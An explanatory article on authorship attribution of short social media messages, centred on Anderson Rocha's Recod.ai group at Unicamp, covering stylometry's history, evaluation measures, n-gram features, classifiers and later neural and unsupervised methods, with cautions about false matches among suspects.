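# Anderson Rocha's research on identifying the authors of short social media messages

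## How writing style can identify an author, and why tweets make it hard

Authorship attribution is the task of choosing the most likely author of a text from a set of candidates. Computer scientists do this with stylometry, the statistical measurement of writing style. For most of the task's history the texts were books and essays, but in a criminal investigation the text may be far shorter. *Authorship Attribution on Micro-Messages* (Cavalcante, 2014) starts from a situation in which somebody uses an anonymous account to harass or impersonate another person, and the police have one message and a list of suspects but no usable network address. Onion routing, which encrypts a user's traffic and relays it through other people's computers, can hide the address, and then the wording of the message may be the best evidence left.

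Anderson Rocha, a computer scientist at the University of Campinas (Unicamp) in Brazil, has worked on the problem since the early 2010s. Rocha leads Recod.ai, an artificial intelligence laboratory at the university, and co-supervised Cavalcante's dissertation. Rocha and seven co-authors later reviewed the field in *Authorship Attribution for Social Media Forensics* (2017).

Cavalcante has modest ambitions for the technique, which is less precise than DNA testing and will rarely be enough evidence for a court case on its own. But it can reduce a long list of suspects to a short one.

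### From word lengths to the Unabomber

In *The Characteristic Curves of Composition* (1887), the American physicist T. C. Mendenhall made the first serious attempt to measure style. He built on a remark by the logician Augustus De Morgan, who thought that the average length of a writer's words might identify the writer. Mendenhall counted the letters in every word, a thousand words at a time, and drew a curve of how many words had one letter, two letters and so on. The curve could show differences that were lost in the average. Two consecutive thousand-word stretches of Thackeray's *Vanity Fair* came to 4,507 and 4,508 letters, yet one had 187 four-letter words and the other 164. Since Thackeray wrote both stretches, the example also shows that the curve can vary within one writer's work.

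John Stuart Mill's writing was easy to tell from Dickens's because Mill used so many prepositions that his most common word length was two letters. Dickens and Thackeray were much harder to separate, even with 10,000 words from each. Mendenhall concluded that a reliable word-length curve would need 100,000 words per writer.

Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the *Federalist* papers, essays of 900 to 3,500 words, anonymously in 1787 and 1788. Hamilton and Madison each had a claim to the same 12 essays, and the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace set out to identify who wrote them, using about 50 pieces of known writing by each man. Sentence length didn't help, because Hamilton averaged 34.55 words and Madison 34.59. *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963), which summarises their book of the following year, instead compares how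 often each man used individual words, above all function words: articles, prepositions, conjunctions and other small words that a writer needs whatever the subject. The most useful word was "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about once in 6,000.

Mosteller and Wallace found that the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, fits Hamilton's use of "upon" rather well. Under that model, if an author would use a word $\lambda$ times on average in a text of a given length, the chance that the word never appears is $e^{-\lambda}$. In a 2,000-word essay, $\lambda$ for "upon" is 6 for Hamilton and 1/3 for Madison, so the chance of finding no "upon" is about 0.25% for Hamilton and 72% for Madison. Its absence therefore favours Madison by a factor of almost 290. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability with new evidence, multiplies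 the prior odds by this factor, and further words shift the odds again. The two statisticians concluded that Madison wrote all 12 essays.

Nobody can check that answer against the truth, as Cavalcante points out, but it agreed with the view that the historian Douglass Adair had already reached from documents. In one of their analyses, Mosteller and Wallace also set aside about half of the essays of known authorship, so that they could calibrate their method on essays they had not used to choose the words. Many of their successors were less careful. According to Stamatatos (2008), in *A Survey of Modern Authorship Attribution Methods*, researchers mostly tried their methods on disputed works until the late 1990s, so they could not measure accuracy. Courts accepted one technique from that period, a charting method known as CUSUM, as expert evidence, while other researchers judged it unreliable.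 Cavalcante recounts that in a live test on BBC television, it failed to tell the writings of England's chief justice from those of a convicted felon.

The best-known criminal case depended on a human reader. In 1995 the Unabomber, who had been sending and planting bombs in the United States since 1978, offered to pause his attacks if a newspaper published his 35,000-word manifesto. The FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008) recounts that the bureau supported publication, hoping a reader would recognize the author. Linda Patrik read the text and asked her husband, David Kaczynski, whether it sounded like his brother Ted. He doubted it at first, but according to Kreuz (2023), he then noticed unusual expressions he remembered his brother using, including "cool-headed logicians".

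Thousands of other people had also named suspects, but David Kaczynski could supply letters and documents that his brother had written. The FBI's linguists concluded that one person had almost certainly written both those and the manifesto. That comparison, together with facts about the bombings and Ted Kaczynski's life, supported the warrant to search his cabin, where agents found bomb components and a live bomb.

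The investigators also had a long text and known writing to compare it with, which they often lack. Kreuz describes a case where each was missing. In 2018, an anonymous official in the Trump administration published an opinion article in *The New York Times* that was too short to analyse. The official then wrote a book, but analysts still could not identify him as Miles Taylor because he had published nothing else for them to compare it with.

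### The tasks and how researchers score them

Suppose the police have a threatening tweet and 50 suspects. Attribution means picking the suspect most likely to have written it, and the 50 suspects are called the candidate set. Authorship verification means deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. For example, an investigator might use it to check whether an anonymous account and one under a real name belong to the same user.

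Attribution tests can be closed-set or open-set. In a closed set, the true author is certain to be among the candidates. For example, a researcher might collect tweets from 50 people, hide some of the tweets and have a program pick which of the 50 wrote each hidden one. In an open set, the true author may be missing from the candidates or from the training data, so a hidden tweet may come from a fifty-first person, and the right answer is then "none of these". Real investigations are usually open. A program built for a closed set will still pick one of the candidates, so it will pick an innocent person if the culprit is not on the list.

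Plain accuracy counts only the program's first choice. Rank-k accuracy is the share of tests in which a correct match is among the k highest-ranked results, which suits a detective who can follow up several leads. In *Writer Identification Using Microblogging Texts for Social Media Forensics*, Alonso-Fernandez, Belvisi and colleagues (2020) reported a rank-5 accuracy above 80% with more than 500 training tweets. Such a figure should be read alongside the number of candidates, because guessing at random among 50 people already gives a rank-5 accuracy of 10%.

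Verification needs another measure, because the program gives each pair of texts a similarity score and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a pair counts as a match. A lower threshold misses fewer true matches but produces more false ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the rates of false matches and missed matches are equal. At an equal error rate of 10%, the program wrongly matches 10% of the pairs by different people and wrongly rejects 10% of the pairs by the same person.

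When a program can leave some tweets unmatched to an author, researchers report precision, the share of the matches it makes that are right, and recall, the share of all true matches that it finds. A program that makes ten matches and gets nine right has a precision of 90%, no matter how many other tweets it leaves unmatched.

### Character and word n-grams

Before a program can compare texts, it has to turn them into features it can count. The most common are n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters or words. Word n-grams preserve some of the word order that single-word counts lose. Stamatatos gives the example of "take on", "the second take" and "take a bath", which a count of single words would record as three occurrences of "take". Two-word n-grams distinguish these phrases, so they can show whether a writer favors one of them.

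Character n-grams look cruder but have proved very useful. The program slides a window, usually four characters wide, along the text one character at a time. Spaces, punctuation and capital letters all count, so the features capture emoticons, runs of exclamation marks and capitalisation habits without anyone having to list them beforehand.

Character 4-grams are also robust to typing errors. Cavalcante uses the example "misspeling", with one "l" missing. It contains seven 4-grams, "miss", "issp", "sspe", "spel", "peli", "elin" and "ling". The correct "misspelling" contains eight, "miss", "issp", "sspe", "spel", "pell", "elli", "llin" and "ling". The two words share five. A program that counts whole words would treat them as unrelated, but one that counts character 4-grams keeps most of the evidence. If the writer always drops that "l", the two odd 4-grams, "peli" and "elin", also help identify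 the writer.

### What is lost in 140 characters

Until 2017, Twitter (now X) limited a message to 140 characters. Schwartz, Tsur and colleagues (2013) collected a corpus for *Authorship Attribution of Micro-Messages* in which tweets averaged 14.2 words. At that length, Mendenhall's 100,000 words would fill about 7,000 tweets, and the Unabomber's manifesto about 2,500.

In a tweet, most words occur once or not at all, so a rate per thousand words means very little. If Hamilton and Madison had written 14-word tweets, about 96% of Hamilton's and 99.8% of Madison's would have contained no "upon". The word's absence from an essay favours Madison by a factor of almost 290, but its absence from a tweet would favour him by a factor of only 1.04. Cavalcante therefore recorded only whether a feature was present in a tweet. Programs that attribute tweets have to combine weak evidence from many features,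 most of which are missing from any given tweet, and they need many tweets known to be by each suspect to learn which features matter.

A second difficulty is that topic can be mistaken for style, a problem noticed since the field began. One of Mendenhall's correspondents counted words in *A Christmas Carol* and found too many seven-letter words in one passage because the name "Scrooge" kept appearing. Mosteller and Wallace called words like "war" dangerous because their rate depends on an essay's subject. They could discard such words because they had thousands of others to work with. A tweet has about 14 words, so a program that discards the ones tied to a subject may have almost nothing left. If it keeps them, it may associate one suspect with football and then attribute any anonymous tweet about football to that person. Using n-grams does not remove the problem, since a run of characters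 from a footballer's name is also an n-gram.

Several researchers have improved their results by joining many short messages into one long document. Schwartz and colleagues object that this requires knowing beforehand that one person wrote all of the messages. That is often a fair assumption for the suspects' own accounts, but for the anonymous messages it may be the question to be answered. Cavalcante adds that there may be only one anonymous message.

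### The first results on Twitter

Layton, Watters and Dazeley (2010), in *Authorship Attribution for Twitter in 140 characters or less*, gathered up to 200 recent tweets from each of 14,000 users and drew 50 users at random. They pooled each user's training tweets into a profile, a list of the character n-grams in those tweets. They assigned each test tweet to the profile that shared the most n-grams with it. With 4-grams, this simple method was correct for 72.9% of single tweets, whereas random guessing would be correct for 2%.

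Much of that success came from the names mentioned in tweets rather than from style. Tweets often address another user by name, with an @ sign, and people tend to talk to the same friends. When Layton and colleagues deleted the names after the @ signs, accuracy fell to 55.5%. Also deleting hashtags (topic labels that begin with #) lowered it to 54.4%. They suspected that random sampling had made the names especially revealing, because 50 strangers rarely have friends in common. The lower figure matters for forensic work, since a careful offender would not greet regular contacts from an anonymous account. Even that figure may be somewhat too high, because the sample included some tweets in languages other than English, and a lone writer in another language is easy to identify.

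Schwartz and colleagues removed these shortcuts from the start by dropping retweets and non-English tweets and replacing user names, web addresses, numbers and dates with neutral tags. They used a support vector machine, a learning algorithm that looks for the boundary that best separates one author's examples from everyone else's. They gave it character 4-grams, word n-grams of two to five words, and a new feature called the "flexible pattern", a template of common words with gaps for rarer ones. "The way I treated her" and "the friends I have had" share no two-word sequence, but both fit the template "the … I".

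With 50 candidates, the program correctly identified the author of a single tweet 50.7% of the time when it had 50 training tweets from each candidate, and 71.2% of the time when it had 1,000. Layton and colleagues had seen their gains level off at about 120 tweets per author, so the continued rise suggests that their method, rather than tweets themselves, caused the plateau. Schwartz and colleagues reached 61.6% on Layton's data, an improvement of 6.1 percentage points. They also tested 1,000 candidates with 200 training tweets each, without the flexible patterns, and identified 30.3% correctly, compared with 0.1% by chance.

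Fourteen words can be enough to identify an author partly because many people have verbal tics. In a sample of 100 users with 180 tweets each, 81 had at least one feature that appeared in 2% or more of their own tweets and in nobody else's. One wrote "yew" for "you", and another ended messages with "lal". But only 18.6% of the tweets contained such a feature, so the program had to rely on weaker evidence for the rest. A handful of users had a unique feature in at least half of their tweets. These were probably automated accounts, such as news feeds, which make any test easier.

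Schwartz and colleagues also let the program answer "don't know" when its confidence was low, partly because the real author may not be among the candidates in practice. With 50 candidates and 1,000 training tweets each, precision rose above 90% at a recall of more than 60%. With 1,000 candidates, the program could still reach 90% precision, but recall fell to 18%. Every tweet in their test came from one of the candidates, so these figures do not show how often the program would answer "don't know" when the true author was missing.

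## The Twitter experiments and the 2017 paper, 2014 to 2017

Schwartz and colleagues had limited computing power, so with 1,000 candidates they could use only 200 training tweets each. They also left single words out of their features, reasoning that character n-grams mostly capture them. Cavalcante thought the classifier was limiting progress. An ordinary support vector machine works poorly with hundreds of thousands of features, which discouraged researchers from adding more. For the 2014 dissertation, Cavalcante borrowed a faster classifier from image recognition and tested it with up to 500 suspects.

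### Preparing ten million tweets

Twitter had changed its rules to bar researchers from sharing collections of tweets, so Cavalcante had to build a new one. In March 2014 Cavalcante searched Twitter for common English function words, listed the public accounts in the results, and downloaded tweets from each account's latest 3,200, the most Twitter would release. This produced about 10 million tweets by 10,000 writers. Accuracy figures from different collections are hard to compare, so Cavalcante also reimplemented the best method of Schwartz and colleagues and ran it on the new tweets.

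Cavalcante then removed retweets, because somebody else wrote the words, along with tweets in other languages and tweets of one or two words, which were too short for the language detector. Programs that sort texts by subject often correct spelling or reduce words to their stems. Cavalcante did neither, since misspellings and odd capitals are part of a writer's style.

Cavalcante replaced exact numbers, dates, times and links with neutral tags because they rarely recur, so a program learns little from them. A tag still records that the writer gave a date. Cavalcante also replaced user names and hashtags, which recur too often and, as Layton and colleagues had found, can identify a writer regardless of style. After tagging, "@maria I will be sleeping @00:00AM" becomes "REF I will be sleeping @TIM". Schwartz and colleagues had replaced user names but not hashtags, so Cavalcante's version of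 the task was probably a little harder. Cavalcante kept emoticons because people tend to have their own favourites.

The program extracted character 4-grams and word n-grams of one to five words from the cleaned text. It kept capital letters and runs of punctuation, and marked the beginning and end of each tweet to pick up habitual openings and sign-offs. In tests with 50 candidates, character 4-grams were the most useful single type of feature, and word n-grams of all five lengths combined did about as well. Even five-word sequences alone beat the 2% expected from guessing. Single words added a good deal to the character 4-grams, contrary to what earlier researchers had assumed. Cavalcante's explanation is that a four-character window is too short to capture a preference for a particular long word, and that many words share their beginnings and endings.

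The drawback was the number of features, about 20,000 for 50 candidates with 50 training tweets each and about 500,000 for 500 candidates with 500 each. The program represented each tweet as a row with one entry per feature, 1 if the tweet contained the feature and 0 if it didn't. A full 140-character tweet has at most 139 character 4-grams, counting the space added at each end, so nearly all the entries are zeros. Cavalcante tried to reduce the number of features, but keeping a random selection always lowered accuracy, and principal component analysis, which merges features that vary together, could not handle that much data.

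### The power mean kernel

A support vector machine relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are. To judge whether a candidate wrote a new tweet $x$, the machine compares it with the training tweets $x_j$ and computes a score:

$$f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,y_j\,K(x,x_j)+b$$

Here $K$ is the kernel, and $y_j$ is $+1$ if the candidate wrote training tweet $j$ and $-1$ if someone else did. The weights $a_j$ and the constant $b$ come from training. The program learns one such function for each candidate and picks the candidate whose function gives the highest score.

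Cavalcante's classifier was the power mean support vector machine, which the computer scientist Jianxin Wu had designed for sorting large numbers of images. Its kernel takes a kind of average of the two examples' values for each feature and adds up the results over all $d$ features:

$$K_p(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{x_i^{\,p}+y_i^{\,p}}{2}\right)^{1/p}$$

The number $p$ determines the kind of average. Zhang and Wu (2018) list the main cases in *Improving CNN linear layers with power mean non-linearity*. At $p=-1$, each term is $2xy/(x+y)$, the chi-square kernel. As $p$ approaches 0, the term becomes the geometric mean, $\sqrt{xy}$. As $p$ goes to minus infinity, it becomes the smaller of the two values, which gives the histogram intersection kernel. For values of 0.2 and 0.6, the three formulas give 0.30, 0.35 and 0.20. Such differences can matter for images. In the software manual, *PmSVM*,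 Wu (2012) recommends the software mainly for histograms, which record how much of each visual feature a picture contains.

Cavalcante represented each tweet as a row of zeros and ones, and on such data all three formulas give the same result. If both tweets contain an n-gram, the average of 1 and 1 is 1 for any $p$. If either tweet lacks it, all three formulas give 0 (taking 0/0 as 0), as does any other negative $p$ in the limit. The kernel therefore counts the n-grams that two tweets share. For example, "misspeling" and "misspelling" share five character 4-grams, so their similarity on those features is 5 at every setting. The ordinary linear kernel, which multiplies the two values for each feature and adds up the products, also gives 5. Schwartz and colleagues had used that same kernel, also with zeros and ones.

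Cavalcante does not mention this, but it follows from the formula. If the program worked as the dissertation describes, the new classifier had no better measure of similarity than the old one, so any gains must have come largely from the training algorithm and its settings.

That algorithm was built to avoid the slow part of training with a complicated kernel, which is comparing each example with many others. Wu's approximation estimates each feature's contribution to the score with a quadratic in $\ln(x+0.05)$, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of features. The approximation barely changes the count of shared n-grams. With $p=-1$ and the constants that Zhang and Wu give for the original version, the estimate for a single n-gram is about 1.01 when both tweets contain it and no more than 0.004 when one of them does not.

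### Speed and accuracy

With 50 candidates, Cavalcante found that training ran between 100 and 1,000 times faster than with the earlier method. The experiments ran on a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. At 1,000 training tweets per candidate, the earlier method had not finished all its tests after more than two days.

The power mean kernel may not have been necessary for this speed. Wu (2012), in *Power Mean SVM for Large Scale Visual Classification*, reported that the software was up to 5 times faster than LIBLINEAR, a program for training linear support vector machines quickly. Wu measured this on images, so the ratio may not hold for tweets. But if it is roughly right, a fast linear program would have given much of the same speed-up. Cavalcante dismisses such programs as only a little faster than an ordinary support vector machine, but reports no test of one. Choosing the settings also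 took less time. Schwartz and colleagues had chosen how strictly the machine should fit its examples by tenfold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the data and checking on the rest, ten times over. According to Wu, the power mean software isn't sensitive to that choice, and the default works well for most problems.

For 50 candidates with 500 training tweets each, Cavalcante reports a gain in accuracy over the earlier method of more than 10 percentage points in one passage and a little over 4 in another. The larger figure includes the benefit of single words. The smaller one comes from a comparison of the two classifiers and may exclude single words, although Cavalcante does not say so. If so, more than half of the improvement came from single words, which earlier researchers had discarded. Rare features may also have helped. With 500 training tweets per author, Schwartz and colleagues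 kept a character 4-gram only if it appeared at least ten times in some author's tweets, whereas Cavalcante required only two.

The dissertation also contains two figures for overall accuracy with 50 candidates, 65% in the Portuguese abstract and 75% in the conclusion. The 65% figure is more believable because the scales on Cavalcante's accuracy graphs stop at 70%, and the group's later results also fit it better.

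### The 2017 comparison

Rocha and Cavalcante then joined six others to write *Authorship Attribution for Social Media Forensics*. The co-authors included Stamatatos, who had written a survey of the field, and Forstall and Scheirer, who had argued that character n-grams are useful for attributing poetry because they capture the sound of words. Like the dissertation, the paper is meant for cases where the text is the only clue because the sender used a prepaid SIM card, public Wi-Fi or onion routing to stay anonymous. It reviews attribution methods that might work on social media and includes a tutorial for newcomers on several methods that can learn from small samples and still handle many authors.

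According to a summary by Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues, the group also ran a comparison on 10 million tweets from 10,000 users. As in the dissertation, the group had found these users by searching for function words. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues later obtained the tweets for their own tests and counted an average of 56 characters in each after cleaning. About 35% of the tweets mentioned another user, so replacing names with tags changed a large part of the collection.

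Besides character and word n-grams, the group tested n-grams of parts of speech. A program labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, then counts sequences of labels. These sequences reveal little about a tweet's subject, but the labelling program makes mistakes and works only in languages it was built for.

The power mean support vector machine now had three rivals:

- A random forest trains many decision trees, each on a random part of the data, and lets them vote.
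- Prediction by partial matching comes from data compression. It learns how likely each character is to follow the few characters before it, and falls back on a shorter stretch when it has not seen the longer one.
- The author-profile method is the one Layton and colleagues had used on Twitter, which compares a tweet with each candidate's pooled n-grams.

Compression may seem an odd way to identify a writer. The idea is that a text compresses best under a model trained on the same person's writing. If candidate $a$'s model gives character $c_i$ the probability $P_a$ after the $k$ characters before it, a message of $n$ characters needs about

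$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 P_a(c_i\mid c_{i-k},\ldots,c_{i-1})$$

bits per character, and the program names the candidate for whom this number is smallest. Take the Twitter user who wrote "yew" for "you". A model trained on that user's tweets would expect a "w" after "ye", so the word would cost few bits. Under most other people's models it would cost many.

With 500 training tweets per author, the best accuracy was 57% for 50 authors and 35% for 1,000. With 50 training tweets per author, the figures were 46% and 28%. Accuracy therefore fell by well under half when there were 20 times as many candidates. Relative to chance, the result for 1,000 authors is more impressive, since 35% is 350 times the rate for guessing and 57% is about 28 times. An investigator will care more about the errors, though. Even with only 50 suspects and 500 known tweets from each, the best program was wrong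 43% of the time. Increasing the known tweets per suspect from 50 to 500, which may be impossible in practice, raised accuracy by only 11 points.

These figures are no higher than those of 2013. Schwartz and colleagues had reached 50.7% with 50 authors and 50 training tweets each, compared with 46% here. The tweets and the treatment of hashtags differed, so the comparison does not show that the older method was better. However, the case for progress depends on Cavalcante's rerun of the older method on the new tweets, where the margin is uncertain.

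The group published its code under an open licence and offered the tweets to other researchers on request, with links to the original accounts removed. This helped anyone who wanted to check or improve on the results, since Twitter's ban on exchanging data had kept Cavalcante from using earlier collections. The code also has a separate procedure for suspects with fewer than ten known tweets. It sets aside a fixed group of test tweets, trains on several random samples and averages the results, because with so few tweets the choice of sample could change the result a great deal.

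### Context, other data and unknown authors

Rocha and the co-authors concluded that forensic work needs algorithms that can use context, process data other than text, and tolerate incomplete knowledge of who the possible authors are.

Cavalcante had already suggested some sources for the first two. The time of a message, the device and browser that sent it, the sender's network of contacts, and the pictures and videos the sender posts might all help to identify that person. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues describe a study of this kind of information by Sultana and colleagues, who ignored the style of the messages and profiled more than 240 Twitter users by their contacts, the links and hashtags they shared, and the times at which they posted. In the best case they identified 94% of the users at the first attempt, and their equal error rate for verification was 4%.

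These results are far better than any obtained from the wording of a single tweet, but they depend on a record of how an account behaves over time, and the police may have only one message from a new account. The results also rely on contacts and hashtags, which Cavalcante had removed from the tweets as unreliable. A careful offender would avoid leaving such traces, so context may work best on people who are not trying to hide.

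A closed-set classifier always picks one of its candidates, even if none of them wrote the text, so unknown authors are a problem even when there is plenty of text. Stolerman, Overdorf and colleagues proposed a method called "classify-verify" in *Breaking the Closed-World Assumption in Stylometric Authorship Attribution* (2014). It picks the most likely candidate, then runs a separate verification step to decide whether to accept that answer. In open-set tests it reached an F1-score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.87, about as good as ordinary classifiers achieve in closed sets. It also detected texts whose authors had deliberately changed their style.

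### Shortening a suspect list

Cavalcante had argued that programs should help to rank the suspects as well as name one, because impersonation and hoaxes make it quite possible that the culprit is not on the list. A support vector machine makes ranking easy because it already computes a score for every candidate.

The test used 500 candidates. With 50 training tweets per candidate, the top-ranked candidate was the true author 35% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. With 200, the true author was among the top 50 in more than 65% of cases, so investigators could start with a tenth of the original suspects.

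Dismissing the other 450 would be risky, because the author was among them in up to 35% of cases. If the culprit was never on the list of 500, the police would get a shortlist of 50 innocent people.

A place on the shortlist is also weak evidence against any one person. Suppose all 500 suspects start with an equal chance of being the author, 0.2% each. If the top 50 contain the author 65% of the time, the average chance for someone on the shortlist is 65% divided by 50, or 1.3%. That is 6.5 times higher than before, which helps investigators decide whom to look at first, but the average person on the list is still almost certainly not the author. Suspects near the top are much more likely to be the author than the rest, though with 50 training tweets each, even the first name was usually wrong. Cavalcante therefore recommends using attribution to direct an investigation or support other evidence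 against a suspect, and expects that it will rarely be enough on its own in court.

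## More messages, neural networks and unknown authors, 2019 to 2026

In the 2017 experiments, a program had to attribute one tweet at a time, but an anonymous account has often posted many. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues used the group's tweets to measure how much the extra messages help. They kept the 3,957 users with at least 1,000 tweets each, 7.8 million tweets in all, and ran tests with up to 1,950 candidates.

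### Pooling an account's tweets

They measured features of each tweet, such as the number of words, the frequency of each letter and the share of nouns. They averaged these measurements over each candidate's known tweets to build a profile of the candidate, and over several anonymous tweets to build a profile of the unknown writer. The program then ranked the candidates by how close their profiles were to the unknown writer's.

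A selection procedure picked the 239 of 672 measurements that worked best together, though as few as 15 beat the best single type of feature. Counts of links, hashtags, quotations and mentions of other users helped a good deal. Counting mentions keeps the names hidden but still records how often the writer addresses other people.

With 1,950 candidates and 1,000 known tweets from each, the program's first choice was right 30% of the time when it had five anonymous tweets, 44% when it had ten and 60% when it had 20. Twenty tweets in this collection come to about 1,120 characters, the length of a long paragraph. But few investigators will have 1,000 known tweets from every suspect. With only five known and five anonymous tweets, the best single type of feature was right 20% of the time among 100 candidates and 9% among 1,950.

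Shortlists were more reliable. The table shows how many top-ranked candidates investigators would have to examine, given 20 anonymous tweets, to have the stated chance of including the author.

| Known tweets per candidate | Chance of including the author | Shortlist from 100 | Shortlist from 1,950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 26 | 529 |
| 10 | 80% | 15 | 318 |
| 20 | 80% | 9 | 166 |
| 100 | 90% | 7 | 138 |

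With one anonymous tweet, Cavalcante needed 200 known tweets per suspect to rank the author in the top tenth in just over 65% of cases. Here, 20 known tweets per suspect were enough to do so in 80% of cases, so extra anonymous tweets seem to help a lot.

In each row, the two shortlists are nearly the same share of the candidates. This is expected, because the number of other candidates doesn't affect an innocent candidate's chance of resembling the anonymous tweets more closely than the true author does. Doubling the number of candidates therefore roughly doubles the number of innocent ones ranked above the author.

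Real suspects may also be harder to tell apart than these users, who were mostly strangers to one another. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues ran the same tests on 93 of Britain's most influential Twitter users. With 1,000 known and 20 anonymous tweets, they correctly identified 28.5% of the influential users at the first attempt from features such as word length and capitalisation, against 48.3% of an equally large group from the general public. The researchers suspect that people with shared interests also share vocabulary, although they did not check whether the influential users were connected. Letter frequencies worked almost equally well on both groups.

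The group's collection has no dates, so the researchers measured how accuracy changes over time using only the 93 influential users, half of whom had tweets spanning more than a year. They took 100 early tweets from each user as known samples and divided the later tweets into three consecutive periods. Rank-5 accuracy fell by about 7 to 14 percentage points from the first of these periods to the last, depending on the features. The selected combination of features lost the least. Investigators would benefit from comparing anonymous tweets with known ones from about the same time.

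### One match among a thousand accounts

Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues also used the profiles for verification. The equal error rate was above 25% with five tweets on each side and just under 14% with 1,000 known and 20 anonymous tweets. The rate barely rose as they added authors, because each decision involves only two profiles.

The number of false matches rises with the number of accounts. Suppose the police compare an anonymous account with 1,000 accounts belonging to innocent people, using a program with a false-match rate of 15%. It will flag about 150 of them. If the culprit's own account is also in the search and the program misses 15% of true matches, it has an 85% chance of flagging that account too. The police then have about 151 accounts to look into, each with about a 0.6% chance of being the culprit's.

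### Neural networks and explanations

Antonio Theophilo, a doctoral student at Recod.ai and a co-author of the 2017 paper, took a different approach to attributing single tweets. In *A Needle in a Haystack* (2019), Theophilo, Pereira and Rocha treated a tweet as a one-dimensional signal, an ordered series of values like a sound recording, and trained deep neural networks to identify its author. A neural network learns from examples which patterns to look for, rather than checking for n-grams from a fixed list, and it can also use the order of those patterns. The title mentions onomatopoeia, words such as "haha" that imitate sounds and that people often spell in their own way. The researchers called their results promising. The work was part of a project to fight fake news by tracing posts to their authors.

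It is hard to see why a neural network chose one author over another, which is a serious drawback if the answer may put somebody under suspicion. Theophilo, Padilha and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Authorship Attribution on Social Media*, adapted a technique called LIME, which can explain a single decision by any classifier. LIME deletes parts of a text at random, records how each deletion changes the classifier's output, and fits a simple formula to the results:

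$$g(z)=w_0+\sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is still in the text and 0 if it has been removed. A large weight $w_i$ means part $i$ counted heavily towards the decision.

Tweets are a problem for LIME because they have so few words to delete. A message of five words has only $2^5=32$ versions, including the original and the empty one. Theophilo, Padilha and colleagues found a way to work with so few versions, and they made the explanation use the same units as the classifier. If the classifier uses character 4-grams, for instance, the explanation can highlight the "peli" in "misspeling" rather than the whole word. An investigator could then check whether an attribution depended on an odd spelling or on the name of a football club, but not whether the attribution was right.

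The same year, *Authorship Attribution of Small Messages Through Language Models* (Theophilo and Rocha, 2022) used language models, networks that learn to predict words from large amounts of text. Such a model already has a general grasp of the language, so it doesn't have to learn English from a few hundred of a suspect's tweets. Theophilo and Rocha also wrote a journal paper with Romain Giot, *Authorship Attribution of Social Media Messages* (2023), and the group's next experiment used its collection of tweets. The experiments were still small compared with the data available. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues note that members of the group had gathered tweets from 50,000 authors but tested only 50 of them.

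### Training without knowing who wrote what

All these classifiers need training tweets with known authors. Bertocco, Theophilo and colleagues (2022) tried to do without such tweets in *Leveraging Ensembles and Self-Supervised Learning for Fully-Unsupervised Person Re-Identification*. They designed their method mainly to find the same person in pictures from different security cameras, and applied it to tweets with small changes. Both tasks are difficult because different people can seem alike, such as students in dark coats on a winter campus or people using the same words to tweet about an election, while one person can look or write quite differently from one occasion to the next.

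The method uses three language models: BERT, T5 and BERTweet, a version of BERT trained on tweets. Each model turns every tweet into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the program measures the distance between each pair of vectors. It then adjusts the distance according to how many near neighbours the two tweets have in common. This produces three tables of distances, $D_1$, $D_2$ and $D_3$, and the program averages them:

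$$\bar D=\frac{D_1+D_2+D_3}{3}$$

The hope is that each model picks up something that the others miss.

The program then clusters the tweets with an algorithm called DBSCAN. A tweet with at least four neighbours within a distance $\varepsilon$ forms the core of a cluster, and cores within $\varepsilon$ of each other join the same cluster. Tweets farther than $\varepsilon$ from every core are outliers. A small $\varepsilon$ splits one author's tweets into several clusters, while a large one puts different authors together. Choosing the best value would require knowing the authors, so the program combines the results for values from 0.5 to 0.7. A tweet that is an outlier at 0.5 remains one, and larger values can only merge the existing dense clusters.

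Each cluster then serves as a provisional author. The program picks a random tweet from every cluster to represent it and trains each language model to reduce this quantity:

$$L=-\log\frac{\exp(f\cdot p_+/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp(f\cdot p_j/\tau)}$$

Here $f$ is the vector of a tweet, $p_+$ is the representative of its own cluster, and $p_1$ to $p_C$ are the representatives of all $C$ clusters. The product $f\cdot p$ measures how similar the two vectors are. $L$ falls as a tweet moves closer to its own representative and further from the others. With $\tau=0.04$, the setting in the experiments, a difference of 0.1 in similarity changes the ratio of two terms by a factor of about 12. A second loss term does the same for the hardest cases by comparing each tweet with the least similar member of its own cluster and the most similar tweet from another. After training, the program recomputes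 the distances and clusters, and it repeats the cycle 15 times.

This procedure does not guarantee that a cluster represents an author rather than a topic. If the first clusters consist of football tweets and election tweets, training could make the models better at recognizing football and elections.

### Finding one tweet and finding them all

For the smaller test, Bertocco and colleagues trained the models on tweets by 50 authors and tested them on 50 others. They used 20 tweets from each test author as queries and put another 300 from each into a gallery of 15,000. For each query, the program ranked the gallery tweets by their distance from the query. The top tweet had the same author as the query 50.0% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. In the larger test, with 500 new authors and 70 gallery tweets from each, the figure was 22.5%, compared with 0.2% for random guessing.

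For comparison, the researchers ran AdHominem, a neural network that learns from labelled examples to decide whether two posts have the same author. It scored 25.5% and 10.8%. The method that learned without labels was about twice as accurate, but the lack of labels may not be the reason, since AdHominem is an older type of network and the other method used three large language models already trained on huge amounts of text. The researchers tested the separate contributions of averaging and clustering only on the pictures of people.

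Mean average precision, another of their measures, was far lower, at 14.3% for 50 authors and 5.0% for 500. Rank-1 accuracy requires just one tweet by the right author at the top of the list. Average precision takes account of where all of that author's tweets appear. If the gallery contains $R$ tweets by the author and the $i$-th of them is at position $r_i$, then

$$AP=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

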